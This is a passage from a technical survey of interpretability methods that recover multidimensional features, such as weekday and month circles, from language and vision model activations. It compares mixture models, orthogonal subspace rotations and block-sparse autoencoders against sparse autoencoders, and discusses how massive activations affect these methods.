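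Training adjusts all these parameters by gradient descent to make the average of $\log p(x)$ as large as possible. Afterwards, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an activation came from region k, known as the region's responsibility for it:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}.$$

This is close to a probabilistic form of K-subspaces. If the noise is equal in all directions and shrinks toward zero, the responsibilities become all-or-nothing, and each activation goes to the region whose flat space is nearest. But these flat spaces pass through the centers $\mu_k$ instead of the origin, so they are affine subspaces. A region also has a limited extent, so a point can lie on its flat space and still be too far from the center to belong to the region.

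Low rank reduces the memory and computation the model needs. A full covariance matrix in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B would take 8.4 million numbers per region, while ten loadings take about 41,000. Computing the density then requires inverting only a 10-by-10 matrix for each region. Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region, at layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, starting from k-means centers computed on a sample of 4 million.

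### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow and cover a single word in different contexts. One region in Llama covers the token "National", and its loadings separate the word's use in the names of historic registers, sports leagues, and commissions and committees. Other regions are broad, such as one for genres of fiction and film. Larger themes extend over several regions. For example, happiness and surprise are in separate regions near each other. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbors, and 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbor. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how much of this overlap is due to the regions being close together.

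The mixture's squared reconstruction error was about a quarter to a third lower than that of k-means with the same number of centers, so the ten local directions in each region left most of the variation around the centers unexplained. Shafran and colleagues report a lower error for the largest mixture than for the SAE in two of the four layers, although they write that SAEs reconstruct better in all settings.

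The loadings also provide little evidence about whether a feature is multidimensional. The model assumes a Gaussian distribution within each region, and a rotation can always split a Gaussian into independent coordinates. The model therefore can't distinguish one ten-dimensional feature from ten unrelated one-dimensional ones.

### Locating and steering concepts

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the mixture can locate the part of an activation that holds a given variable. If it can, replacing that part with the same part of another prompt's activation should change the model's answer accordingly. The four variables were three facts about cities and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For PCA, SAEs and the mixture, they used labels to train a mask that selects which components to swap. The table compares the percentage scores of these methods with those of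 two supervised methods, a mask on the activation's original coordinates and a search for the best subspace.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Supervised mask | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
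| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture did better than the SAE every time. However, Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures for this test instead of using the large ones. The new mixtures had 25 to 250 regions and 10 to 50 loadings per region, and were fitted to the benchmark's own training prompts, which gave them an advantage over SAEs trained on general text.

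On Gemma, using only the centers worked as well as the full mixture for facts about cities, but lowered the score for the answer position from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyzer, which has one center for all activations and must rely on its loadings, also matched the mixture on cities but scored only 35% on the answer position. The facts about cities can therefore be recovered from either the centers or global directions, while the answer position needed both regions and local directions.

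To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way toward a region's center, then had a language model rate the resulting text for fluency and for the intended concept. The median score was about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. The gain over SAEs came from stronger expression of the concept, as fluency was slightly lower on average. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction per concept, scored higher still. These tests used only the centers, so they are evidence that position in activation space matters, but they don't test whether the local subspaces matter.

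Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested the subspaces in *MAxBench*. They chose the region most associated with a concept, such as animals or weekdays, drew random points from it, and moved activations toward those points. A language model then rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria, which were presence of the concept, fluency, following the prompt, and variety (for instance, whether all seven days appeared). The final score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, which is low if any of them is close to zero.

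The mixture scored 1.40 over six concepts on Gemma-3-1B, compared with 0.99 for groups of SAE latents and 1.04 for the best single direction. Affine subspaces fitted to examples of each concept scored between 1.54 and 1.59. But random points scattered in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, so most of the benefit on this model comes from that average. This baseline did substantially worse on the other three models, which suggests that the directions matter more there.

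The results for weekdays vary widely between models:

| | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture region | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference between two averages | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| PCA on weekday examples, with a center | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |

The failure on Llama could mean that the chosen region mostly represented something other than weekdays, or that it covered only one or two days. A mixture initialized with K-means, which groups nearby points, can easily put opposite sides of the weekday circle in different regions.

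### Why a mixture is not a sum

The responsibilities are soft, but they add up to 1 and express uncertainty about which single region produced the activation. An activation therefore cannot belong fully to two regions at once. If two regions each have a responsibility of one half, the reconstruction lies halfway between them, whereas in the additive model that Bhalla and colleagues use, an activation with two features contains both contributions at full strength.

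Every feature that doesn't determine the region has to be represented by the ten loadings or treated as noise. Suppose the regions divide text by topic, and weekdays occur in news, emails and timetables. Each of those regions then needs its own copy of the weekday plane, and nothing in the model links the copies. With 20 active planes, even one region would need 40 loadings. Fel and colleagues also found this problem in artificial data, where the mixture broke up or collapsed shapes that had been added together.

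### A rotation that separates variables

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) assume that activations are sums of feature vectors. They also assume that features come in independent groups, with at most one feature per group active at a time, as with the possible values of the previous token. A network could then save space by superposing features within each group, and avoid interference between groups by giving them orthogonal subspaces.

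Huang and Hahn trained a small autoencoder to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. It placed each group in its own subspace of about five dimensions, and the two subspaces were orthogonal.

To find such subspaces from activations alone, they learn an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and cut the new coordinates into S blocks. If $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is block s of the rotated activation $R h_n$, training minimizes the average distance to the nearest neighbor within each block:

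$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m\neq n}\ \big\|\hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_m^{(s)}\big\| \qquad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I.$$

We can see why this works from the 84 sums of a weekday and a month, on which self-expression failed. The 84 points fall on only seven positions in the weekday plane and only 12 in the month plane, so every point has a neighbor at distance zero in each plane. If we rotate the space by 45° so that each new plane mixes the two circles equally, all 84 points land in different places and every distance is positive, so the correct planes score better on the objective.

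There is also a looser justification for data without such clean groups. Distances to nearest neighbors can be used to estimate entropy, so shrinking them should lower the entropy of each block. The total correlation, which measures the dependence among all the blocks, is

$$\sum_{s} H(\hat h^{(s)}) - H(\hat h),$$

and a rotation does not change the last term. Lower entropy within the blocks thus means less dependence between them, which is also the aim of independent subspace analysis.

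Merging determines the block sizes. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Huang and Hahn start with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. After some training, they estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. They merge pairs above a threshold, continue training, and stop when no pair exceeds it. The best setting gave 11 to 13 subspaces per layer, and training took about two hours per layer on one H100 GPU.

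### Tests on known circuits

Earlier work showed how GPT-2 small solves two tasks, and therefore what information its activations must contain at certain points. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced the part of the activation in one subspace at a time with the corresponding part from an altered prompt. In a good partition, almost all of the effect should come from a single subspace.

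For the year, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and no other subspace had an effect above 5.4 points. They summarized five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if only one has any. They also computed it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, so that the coefficient would not be high merely because one huge subspace contained everything. The coefficient averaged 0.71, compared with 0.32 and 0.38 for two ways of dividing up principal components and 0.21 for a random rotation.

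The best partition built from SAE features averaged 0.56. Huang and Hahn built it by clustering decoder directions by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, and finding the main directions of each cluster's reconstructions. They then assigned directions to the clusters in order, giving each cluster only directions perpendicular to those already assigned. This puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because a cluster that overlaps an earlier one loses part of its content.

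Both figures come from the best of several settings, chosen using the same tests that produced the figures, but 22 of the 24 settings for the rotation scored above 0.56. The results were also sensitive to the choice of training text. Training on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, lowered the best setting's score from 0.71 to 0.61.

Swapping the contents of a subspace can also give misleading results, because it can create activations that never occur naturally and that trigger an otherwise unused pathway. Huang and Hahn reply that this happens only when subspaces depend strongly on each other, and that their training objective discourages such dependence.

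In larger models, they tested conflicts between memory and context. They gave the model a prompt stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the prize again, so the model could copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Replacing both mentions of the name with an invented one removes the basis for recall, while replacing only the first disrupts copying. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which originally copied about 60% of the time, one 256-dimensional subspace controlled recall. When they replaced its contents with those from prompts with two invented names, the model copied every time. Using contents from prompts where only the first name was invented had no effect. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Recall and copying were similarly separated in subspaces of Gemma-2-2B, though nobody knows the full circuits in either model.

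### The limit on perpendicular subspaces

Perpendicular subspaces can't have more dimensions in total than the space that contains them. GPT-2 small has room for at most 384 perpendicular planes, or 24 perpendicular subspaces of 32 dimensions each. The method therefore allows superposition within a subspace but not between subspaces. A weekday plane would be a small part of a larger subspace, and finding it would require a second method.

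This assumption failed in some of Huang and Hahn's small autoencoders. With four groups and only ten dimensions, the network superposed two of the groups, so no rotation could have separated them. Groups also overlapped when each was inactive 75% of the time. This is a serious problem for language models, where most features are inactive on almost every token.

### Positions and variables

Both methods still provide information that a list of directions lacks. A region's center is a position, and moving an activation toward it works differently from adding a direction. At Gemma's layer 18, steering toward centers scored 0.24 on average, while adding the same centers to the activation scored 0.12. A region's loadings describe variation that may be meaningful only near its center, such as the different uses of "National".

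The perpendicular subspaces behave more like variables in a program. To change the previous token from "John" to "Mary" with an SAE, one has to switch off one latent and switch on another, which requires knowing that the two are mutually exclusive. With a subspace for the previous token, one replaces the contents of that subspace, whatever the two names are. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces for the previous token, the position in the text and the topic, and each kept its role across inputs. But another subspace encoded whether a relatively rare token had occurred before, and otherwise encoded the current token. Two of the 11 subspaces had no clear interpretation.

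## Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Block-sparse models describe an activation as a sum of multidimensional units, whereas an SAE sums only single directions and a mixture of regions can't add its units together. Like an SAE, they have an encoder and a decoder, but the decoder directions are grouped into blocks of a fixed size, and all the directions in a block switch on or off together. A block of two directions could represent the weekday plane as one unit. Blocks need not be perpendicular to each other, so their dimensions can add up to far more than the activation space has.

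### From a prior to a penalty

Fel and colleagues derive the penalty on active blocks from the prior already described, in which a feature is either off or equally likely to be anywhere in a ball. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is on, $V$ the volume of its ball, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in each coordinate, and $z_g$ the vector of coordinates of block $g$.

The most probable code for x minimizes the negative logarithm of the prior times the likelihood. The noise contributes the squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$. A block that is off contributes $-\log(1-p)$, and a block that is on contributes $-\log(p/V)$, wherever in the ball its position lies. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants leaves half the squared error plus a penalty λ for every active block, where

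$$\lambda = \sigma^2\log\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p}.$$

For a feature that is on 1% of the time, with a ball of radius 10σ, λ is $7.6\sigma^2$ if the feature is a line, $10.3\sigma^2$ if it is a plane and $12.9\sigma^2$ if it has three dimensions. The penalty for a plane is therefore larger than for one line but smaller than for two. These numbers take σ as the unit of length. Other units would change λ, because the formula compares a probability with a density, but the penalty would still be based on the number of blocks.

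The penalty also must not depend on the choice of axes within a block. Rotations can move $z_g$ to any point at the same distance from the origin, so the penalty can depend only on the length $\|z_g\|$. The same holds for the rule that selects blocks. Applying a ReLU to each coordinate would introduce a dependence on the axes, because it would confine a plane's contributions to one quarter of the plane, and the axes would determine which quarter.

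When a block is active, the length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position of $z_g$ shows the feature's value. Since the learned axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to a block's contributions before interpreting the position.

### Three encoders

Fel and colleagues propose three block-sparse featurizers that approximate the best code in a single pass:

- The vanilla version learns a linear encoder and a decoder separately, and keeps the k blocks with the longest $z_g$.
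- The Grassmannian version uses the transposed decoder as its encoder, apart from one learned scale factor, and keeps the directions within each block perpendicular. It therefore projects the activation onto every block and keeps the k longest projections.
- The group lasso version multiplies each $z_g$ by $\max(1-\theta_g/\|z_g\|,\,0)$, where $\theta_g$ is a learned threshold. It also adds a penalty on the sum of the lengths.

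These encoders select all their blocks at once, whereas the greedy methods of classical block-sparse recovery select them one at a time. An encoder can therefore select a block because a different active feature has a large component in that block's subspace.

### A penalty on rank

The subspace-aware SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi is close to the vanilla version. It also keeps the blocks with the longest codes, but adds

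$$\lambda_{\text{dim}}\sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*$$

to the squared error, where $E_g$ is the block's part of the encoder. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It makes each block pay for the directions it uses, so a block with room for six dimensions can settle on fewer.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a recovery theorem for a single feature. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, that each block has at least $d$ directions, that only one block may be active at a time, and that $\lambda_{\text{dim}}$ is between 0 and $t^2/d$. Under these assumptions, every global minimum of the objective sends almost all inputs to the same block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace.

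The reason is that a second block adds a penalty for its own directions, even if it serves only some of the inputs. For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda_{\text{dim}} = 0.1$, one block reaches an objective of 0.19. If two blocks each take a pair of opposite quarters of the circle, the objective is at least 0.33. Without the nuclear norm, the two blocks could share the circle without increasing the objective.

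Neither paper proves that a trained encoder recovers the right blocks from sums of features, so the evidence for this case is experimental. Fel and colleagues take the dictionary as given in their derivation, and Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem applies only when a single feature is present. Dalili and Mahdavi state that extending the theorem to several features would require showing that the encoder still selects the correct blocks.

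### Known shapes added together

Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were lines, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. The features' subspaces had about 240 dimensions in total, so the features were in superposition. Each activation was a noiseless sum of four features. To score a model, they matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how well that block alone reproduced the feature's contribution. For the SAE, they used the d best-fitting latents for a feature with d dimensions.

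| Model | Average $R^2$ | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Someone who knew the active subspaces could reach 0.99 by least squares.

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 for language models, also has low-dimensional units. But its encoder passes the input through a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values, and it selects units across a whole batch of activations. Fel and colleagues fixed both problems by removing the LeakyReLU and selecting units separately for each activation.

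The mixture fails for a different reason, which is that it explains each activation by only one region. Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces, but chose several for each activation and fitted their contributions together. The large improvement suggests that the mixture had found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly. They call this fix a heuristic because it contradicts the mixture's model of the data.

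This test favors the block models because the data match their assumptions exactly and each model used the best settings found in a sweep. The best vanilla model, for instance, allowed four active blocks, the true number of active features.

### Features that occupy two blocks

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a similar test with less tuning. A Grassmannian model with 256 blocks of three directions reached an average $R^2$ of 0.77, while an SAE with the same number of parameters reached 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents after training, based on when they were active, raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the Grassmannian model stayed at 0.77 while the grouped SAE fell to between 0.41 and 0.59. Learning the blocks during training therefore works clearly better than grouping latents afterwards,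 at least on data of this kind.

Some features still split, nearly always across two blocks that held nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so a single block could capture each shape. Using exactly as many blocks as features did not prevent splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. This last result is a serious problem for real models, where nobody knows how many features are active.

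Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule for overlapping blocks. If two blocks have similar subspaces, only the one with the longer code may be active on a given input, and a block that repeatedly loses this comparison is eventually excluded permanently. The share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%. They did not achieve this improvement with blocks of different sizes. Selecting by length favored large blocks, dividing the length by the square root of the block size favored small ones, and two other selection rules also failed.

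They also trained block models on two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP. Most of the features they examined in these models were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used object labels to gather features into single blocks. They initialized blocks with the main directions of labeled objects' patches in DINOv3, then rewarded the blocks for responding to those objects. A language model compared the image regions to which each block responded most strongly and found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs, compared with 67.9% for blocks that received the same rewards but were initialized without the labels. Initialization therefore seems to strongly affect what a block ends up representing.

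### How many dimensions a block fills

We can't choose the right block size from reconstruction alone, because reconstruction keeps improving as blocks grow. Fel and colleagues therefore estimated how many bits it takes to transmit a DINOv3 activation to within a fixed error. The total includes the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which directions are active. With four directions per block, naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 selects 64 directions and takes 164 bits. Naming 64 active directions individually out of the same 32,768 takes 664 bits.

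Fel and colleagues allowed an error of 20% of the variance, because coarsening DINOv3's activations by that much hardly affected image classification or segmentation. At this error, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. The vanilla version did best with blocks of one to three, so single directions sometimes did as well as larger blocks. Description length varied little near these minima, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any exact size. Each comparison held the number of blocks fixed, so a model with blocks of three had three times as many directions as the SAE it was compared with.

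They then measured how much of its space each block uses. The stable rank of a block compares the spread in all its directions with the spread in the strongest one. With covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ for the block's coordinates, it is

$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\max_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The average stayed near three even when blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, so Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average.

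That number depends on the measure. They also report the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, which gives more weight to weak directions. It was about ten for blocks of 16 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. Both numbers can be right, because a block with three equally strong directions and 13 others with an eighth of their variance has a stable rank of 3.2 and an effective rank of 9.6. Neither measure determines whether the weak directions belong to the feature.

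A three-dimensional block also does not necessarily hold a three-dimensional feature. In their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that captured up to three unrelated lines. The separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues could have helped to detect such cases, but Fel and colleagues did not apply either one to their blocks.

Some blocks do have a clear meaning. Fel and colleagues rendered 12 three-dimensional models under a moving sun and searched for blocks that varied with the light. The length of one block's code varied with the amount of sunlight, and the length of another's varied with the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. They expect an SAE to split the lighting feature into many directions, but report no SAE results for these images.

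### All curve orientations in one block

The image classifier Inception-v1 allows a more direct comparison, because researchers already knew that some of its neurons detect curves. Each neuron responds to a limited range of orientations. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between these ranges, but each latent also covers only part of the circle. Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block of up to 16 dimensions that was active at every orientation.

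They rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic, which completes one cycle per turn, accounted for 59% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%. The response traces the same kind of curve as the one for the hours of the day. The second harmonic is unchanged when the artificial curve turns by 180°, which could explain why some known curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations.

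As a check, Fel and colleagues fed the block a pure first harmonic plus random noise. The second and third harmonics then held only about 0.04% each, so noise can't explain the original result. The check is less informative about the purpose of the higher harmonics, because any smooth closed curve other than a circle or ellipse has higher harmonics.

The first three harmonics need six dimensions, so they could not have fit in a three-dimensional block, the size that Fel and colleagues used for most of their work on DINOv3.

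Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks affect a model's output using SDXL, which generates images from text. Setting a block for pretzels to different values changed the generated pretzel, and nearby values gave similar images. These are selected examples, with no score comparing them with steering by SAE latents. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to robot models and reports blocks for perception, language and progress through a task.

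### Absorption in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on language models, at layer 7 of GPT-2 small and layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Their main GPT-2 model had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared it with three types of SAE that also had 24,576 directions, with 120 active per token.

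One of their main measures is absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that begin with S. It may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word already encodes its first letter. Someone who relied on the first latent would then miss "short". Mean absorption measures how much of a feature other latents supply when its main latents don't fully represent it. Full absorption is the share of cases in which none of the main latents activate and another latent represents the feature instead.

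Dalili and Mahdavi extended an existing first-letter benchmark to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and animals. They also tested whether the units that detect a family, either one block of six directions or up to six SAE latents, indicate which member is present.

| GPT-2 measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean | 11.3% | 21.7% |
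| First-letter absorption, full | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Family absorption, mean | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Family absorption, full | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Correct family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

In Mistral, the months, which the SAE had split among 12 latents, formed a complete ring in calendar order inside one block.

Dalili and Mahdavi also steered Mistral on prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday block's subspace from the activation on "Monday" lowered the probability that the next word was a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. In the same test with months, the probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

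For the opposite test, they replaced the weekday or month in the prompt with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the block's average contribution for the concept at twice its normal strength. This raised the probability of weekdays from 5.0% to 80.1% and of months from 5.6% to 78.7%. Control vectors of the same length gave at most 11.3%.

These interventions show that the blocks affect the output, but not that their extra dimensions matter, because the probability covers all weekdays or months together and the added vector has a single direction. Moving the activation from Monday to Tuesday within the block would test this better.

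### What the blocks cost

The reconstruction score compares the language model's predictions before and after replacing its activations with reconstructions. It is 100% if the predictions are equally good and 0% if they are as bad as when the activations are set to zero. The subspace-aware SAE loses 1.3%, more than four times the 0.3% that the best SAE loses, although the difference is only one percentage point.

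The subspace-aware SAE's drawback is clearer when the models reconstruct equally well. In a series of smaller dictionaries, with 12,288 directions, it needed 240 active coordinates to reconstruct as well as SAEs with 60.

| | Subspace-aware SAE, 240 active | TopK SAE, 60 active | BatchTopK SAE, 60 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 14.8% | 11.0% | 18.5% |
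| First-letter absorption, full | 7.2% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Family absorption, mean | 36.6% | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Correct family member | 68.0% | 66.1% | 56.0% |

At equal reconstruction, most of the advantage over the TopK SAE disappears, except in full absorption. But the 240 coordinates make up 40 blocks, fewer than the SAEs' 60 latents. If a person can understand a block as easily as a latent, the blocks still give a shorter description.

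The interpretability scores cast some doubt on that. They come from a test in which a language model writes an explanation of a unit from example texts, then uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate the unit. The blocks scored 83.2%, and the three types of SAE scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. Such a block is harder to describe than a latent for one kind of word, and it merges features that a finer dictionary would separate. The test uses only the length of a block's code, so it doesn't show whether people or language models can interpret positions within the block.

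### Block size and the choice of metric

Some of the benefits may come from how Dalili and Mahdavi measured them. For family absorption, they counted the contribution of a whole block but only one SAE latent at a time. A block's score can therefore include contributions that an SAE splits among several latents. This is a reasonable way to measure whether one unit holds a concept, but it favors larger units.

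The first-letter benchmark scores single coordinates for every model, which is fairer, but it counts full absorption only when the main coordinates are almost exactly zero. All the coordinates of an active block are usually nonzero, so the benchmark can miss a failure when the block is active for some other reason.

The test of family members has a different problem. It considered only units that were active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Tuesday would normally fail this requirement, although six latents that each respond to a different day could identify all seven days. The rule therefore excludes many of the SAE latents best suited to the task. Choosing latents by how well they predict the member would give a better comparison.

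Block size also affects the results. The table shows models with 12,288 directions and 120 active coordinates. In this comparison, the test of family members allowed up to 24 directions.

| | Blocks of 2 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 6 | Blocks of 8 | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 12.3% | 14.7% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
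| Family absorption, mean | 51.4% | 36.0% | 25.5% | 5.1% | 49.7% |
| Correct family member | 92.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.4% | 84.5% |

Family absorption falls steadily as blocks get larger, but blocks of two do no better than the best SAE. If the benefit came mainly from giving circular features such as weekdays and months their own plane, blocks of two should have helped. Larger blocks may instead help by grouping whole categories, though families such as countries and animals may actually need more dimensions. However, with 60 active coordinates, blocks of two did reduce family absorption, to 29.2% compared with 43.4% for the best SAE.

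The nuclear norm is meant to make the block size matter less, but it only partly does. In a test on artificial data with blocks of ten, it reduced the number of dimensions that blocks used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. For eight-dimensional features, the number barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9.

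## Which assumptions hold on real activations

Each guarantee for recovering subspaces depends on several assumptions about the data. The table gives a telling measurement from the cases for each one.

| Assumption | Methods or results that need it | Measurement | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point lies in one subspace | Self-expression, K-subspaces, mixtures of regions | 99.8% of the variation between clock hours lies outside the weekday plane, so one activation can hold both a day and an hour | Weekdays fail, image patches come closest |
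| Low affinity between subspaces | Most theorems that allow dependent subspaces | Most pairs of quantities in arithmetic have subspaces that are closer than chance | Numbers |
| Points spread well inside each subspace | Inradius conditions, theorems for random points | Activations form seven clusters, 44° to 60° apart | Weekdays |
| Small noise without structure | Lasso and greedy search on noisy data | Context scatters each day's activations by 0.65 circle radii | Weekdays |
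| Flat subspaces of known dimension | K-subspaces, blocks of fixed size | A curve for one quantity needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance | Character counts |
| Independent features | Independent subspace analysis, recovery of typical sets | Months occur together with seasonal words, which is enough to produce their circle | Months |
| Enough samples of each feature | All of them | 188 named objects gave only a rough sphere | Star positions |

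Seven exact weekday vectors cover their plane well enough for self-expression to link them in a single loop, but real text supplies thousands of activations per day. A Monday that lies between two other Mondays at nearly the same angle can be written as a combination of those two whose coefficients have an ℓ1 norm barely above 1, while using Thursday and Friday gives a norm of 1.11. So ℓ1 minimization would link Mondays to Mondays, and spectral clustering would probably return seven groups. With a little noise, each group looks like a line, and the method would report seven directions instead of one plane. Clustering an SAE's decoder directions largely avoids this problem, because a dictionary has only a few directions for each day.

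Measurements of whole layers reveal further violations that studies of a single feature can miss.

### A few very large numbers

Most language models produce massive activations, enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) found them in 20 of 24 recent open models, counting values that were above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's activation. In Gemma-2-9b, one coordinate reached 1,656 in an activation with a median size of 1.5. If the other coordinates were Gaussian with that median size, their combined length would be about 133, and this one coordinate would supply 99% of the activation's squared length. Two activations with the same huge coordinate therefore point in almost the same direction, whatever the text is about.

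Some models avoid this problem. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models that Chen and colleagues tested had no such values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers used a different optimizer.

Massive activations also make a layer strongly anisotropic, which means that most of its variance lies in a few directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. K-subspaces would then tend to use one of a plane's two dimensions for this component. The component can also hide poor reconstruction. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and an SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

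$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

Delisle and Tan had already subtracted the mean, so doing that does not help. Dropping the first token of each text lowers the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This may explain some disagreements between studies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models, including Llama-3-8B, require hundreds.

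Discarding activations that are many times longer than the median is a better filter. For a public set of Qwen SAEs, this removed only about 0.8% of activations and reduced the error ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Rescaling each activation can also work. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE, the ratio is 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 after centring and normalizing them.

Whitening rotates the data to its principal components and gives them all equal variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Removing the first component before training, then adding it back to the reconstruction, lowered the error outside that component by nearly as much without this increase in total error. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) similarly found that whitening improved concept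 detection but worsened reconstruction.

Whitening is an invertible linear map if every component has some variance, so it preserves the dimensions of flat subspaces and their independence from each other. But it changes the angles between subspaces, can stretch a circle into an ellipse, and amplifies noise in directions where the data barely varies.

### A mean far from zero

Activations can also share a large constant offset. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it with

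$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

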